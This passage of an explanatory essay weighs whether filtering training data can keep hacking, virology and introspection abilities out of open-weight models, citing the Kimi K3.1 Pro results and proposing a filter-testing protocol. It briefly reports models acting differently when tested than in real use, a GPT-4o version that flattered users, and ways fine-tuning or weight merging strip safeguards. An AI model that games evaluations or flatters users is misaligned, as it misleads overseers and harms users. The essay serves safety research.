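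The filter probably fails on niche topics, where rare facts should be easier to remove, because it leaves the surrounding field in place. A model trained without cake recipes could work one out from recipes for bread and biscuits and an explanation of baking powder. This would be much harder if the filter had removed all of cookery and food chemistry. Rarity therefore helps a filter only when the model can't infer the missing fact from the remaining text. Removing the whole field deals with this problem but also removes more harmless knowledge.

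### What the introspection result leaves open

The result reported by Macar and colleagues is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem, because they varied only the preference data. The capability might have the structure

$$P \text{ and } (d_1 \text{ or } d_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } d_8),$$

where $P$ is something the model learned in pretraining and $d_1$ to $d_8$ are the eight domains of preference data. A developer who filters the preference data would then have to remove all eight domains, but a developer who could remove the source of $P$ would need to do nothing else. The experiment doesn't show whether a filter could remove $P$, or how much text it would have to catch.

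Whether filtering works also depends on the type of capability. Noticing an injected concept requires no particular facts, but virology does. A model that has never read about viruses can't learn virology from preference pairs about mathematics, whatever the training method. A filter on pretraining data could therefore keep out knowledge of viruses even if any single domain of preference data were sufficient for introspection.

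The result applies to filtering preference data. A developer who finds an unwanted side effect of preference training can't assume that it comes from one labelled part of the dataset, and deleting the most suspicious part may change little.

### The case for filtering and the open questions

One argument for filtering is that other protections are weak in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A user can switch off a separate program that screens requests and answers. Further training can also undo protections inside the model, often much sooner than their designers report, according to Casper and colleagues. In the biology experiment, filtering lasted longer than such protections.

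Bengio and colleagues therefore consider filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities and promising for making open-weight models harder to misuse. They also think developers may need several layers of protection, because each layer has weaknesses. The filtering experiments support this modest claim.

Filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt, which matters more now that models can search for documents and carry out long tasks. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search it badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, filtering would still offer some protection when a model has web access.

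Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. They suspect that success depends on how a developer builds the filter, but this is hard to check because developers disclose little about their filters. Mistakes are also expensive to correct, because a developer may discover that a filter failed only after a long training run and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

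Deciding what counts as harmful is also difficult. A filter that catches harmful instructions in English may miss the same instructions in Swahili. A page about weaknesses in a country's response to epidemics could help a health ministry or an attacker. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering errors can lower the quality of the remaining data.

The most important open question for the removal argument is whether unsafe capabilities can arise from harmless data. A better classifier would solve the problem if a model learned something dangerous from documents that the filter missed, but even a perfect one would fail if the model inferred it from harmless documents, because there would be no dangerous text to find. Models make such inferences with the same general reasoning that makes them useful, so a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the product.

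Both reviews leave the question open. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data relates to emergent capabilities. Casper and colleagues call for realistic experiments on the most advanced models to measure how much harmless data, and of what quality, is needed for a dangerous capability to arise, and how this changes with model size. The grammar experiments are a limited guide because a working attack requires many correct steps, and a model that can infer each one separately may still fail to combine them.

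### Cybersecurity as the hard case

Attackers and defenders of computer systems need nearly the same knowledge. For example, both have to recognise a buffer overflow, a mistake in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for, whether they want to exploit it or fix it. A public warning about a flaw helps administrators repair their machines, but also helps attackers find unrepaired ones. Ordinary textbooks on programming and operating systems are useful to both sides.

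AI tools have the same double use. Bengio and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google system that searches for unknown software flaws and reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. They warn that such tools can also help attackers. Casper and colleagues give hacking and cyber defence as an example of capabilities so closely connected that it remains unclear whether filtering can limit one and keep the other.

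Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot had traced the model's hacking ability to security-related text in mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although training it on security tasks comes close.

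The company tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for the previous Kimi model and a rival open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

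| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5 |

Without the filter, the new model's solve rate was 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's. With the filter, it was 47.7 points higher, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect of filtering. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success in a single attempt would be about 13 per cent for K3, 43 per cent for the filtered model and 54 per cent for the unfiltered one. By that measure, filtering prevented about 28 per cent of the improvement, so most of it remained. This is only a rough correction, because real tasks vary in difficulty.

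The remaining ability may have come from general coding, from security text that the filter missed, or from earlier training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the filter probably didn't affect what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. As in the introspection experiment, the starting model already had much of what the test required. The comparison shows that filtering the later stages wasn't enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered security text from the start.

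Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to prevent hacking altogether. The filter made a difference by a related standard, because the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the filtered one scored below it. But the filtered model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

Moonshot also argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that get little attention. In the same month, China's government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, but only restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Officials can apply that distinction to finished tools more easily than developers can apply it to training documents, because the same page on memory errors could help build either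 kind of tool.

### Where filtering can't work

When a capability has too many sources to remove, a developer can change the training step that produces it. For introspection, that would mean avoiding training methods that contrast answers, even though they improve the assistant's general quality. This change would also do little to protect a model whose weights are published, because anyone could then do the short training run that produces the capability.

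The developer can also add a step that suppresses the capability. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant methods for longer, or during pretraining, much as Glarou and Jaggi did with medical knowledge.

If training can't prevent the capability, the developer needs to know that the model has it before deciding how to release it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test AI models, jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the model's release date and 27 July as the deadline for publishing its weights, so Moonshot could still have changed its plans during the 11 days between them.

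Testing an open-weight model as released isn't enough, because users can modify it. Casper and colleagues recommend also testing it after hostile fine-tuning. Among the leading open-weight models they surveyed, they knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release. Tests can also miss a capability because a model may behave differently during a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between the two.

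Restricting access works even when nobody knows where a capability came from. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss in the same way, because users already have copies of the weights. However, fewer outsiders can study or adapt a closed model.

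Compromises between fully open and fully closed release have technical problems. A company can publish part of a network and keep the remaining layers on its own server, but sending data back and forth slows the model down, and in existing research on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Another approach lets users run an encrypted model, but only on inputs that the company has encrypted for them. Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a modern assistant.

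### A test to run before relying on a filter

The experiments on filtering and attribution suggest a way to find out whether a filter will prevent a particular capability. Before starting, the developer should choose a harmless proxy for the capability, a score above which a model counts as having it, and the largest acceptable loss of general ability.

The developer first trains one model on the full data and another without the direct data, meaning the documents that the filter is designed to catch. Other text from the same corpus replaces those documents, and the developer runs the same tests on both models. If the filtered model still has the capability, the filter has already failed. If the filtered model lacks it, the developer then finds out how close the remaining data comes to supplying the capability.

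The developer estimates which of the remaining documents most helped the model on the proxy test, removes those as well, and trains again. The developer also trains a control model with the same amount of random text removed, matched as in the study by Dai and colleagues. If removing the influential text does much more damage than removing the random text, the filter missed an important source, and a person should read those documents to see what they have in common. If neither removal does much damage, the remaining ability may have many interchangeable sources, or the influence estimates may be wrong.

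To help distinguish these explanations, the developer might remove a quarter, a half and three quarters of the domains that seem most relevant, and measure the capability and general usefulness each time. A sharp fall in the capability after a small cut would suggest that a better filter could work. If capability and usefulness decline together, filtering by domain can't separate them.

These steps require seven datasets: the full data, the filtered data, the filtered data without the influential text, its random control, and the three larger cuts. Training on each with five seeds takes 35 runs, which few developers could afford at full size. If training text grows in proportion to model size, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about a thousandth of the computation of a full-size model with 32 billion, so all 35 runs would take about 3 per cent of the computation for one full-size run.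 Repeating them with 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters, to see whether the filter weakens as models grow, would bring the total to about 18 per cent, plus the computation for the influence scores.

Finally, the developer trains the filtered models further and records how quickly the capability returns. One set of models should train on the missing subject, to imitate an attacker, and another on ordinary text, because customers may restore a capability without intending to. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure resistance in different units, including training steps, tokens, computation and human effort. The amount of new text and the total cost are the most informative for deciding on a release, because thousands of training steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also warn that attackers have other methods, such as merging the model with another or deleting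 some of its weights. The developer should therefore try several attacks and judge the filter by the cheapest one that works.

| Result | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| The capability disappears with the direct data and is expensive to restore | Use the filter as one layer of protection |
| It disappears only when the influential text goes too | Widen the filter and repeat the test |
| It fades only as general usefulness fades | Change the training step or restrict access |
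| It disappears but soon returns with further training | Keep the weights private, or treat the model as having the capability |

The filter may work less well for the full-size model, so the developer should also test that model, including after further training, before publishing its weights.
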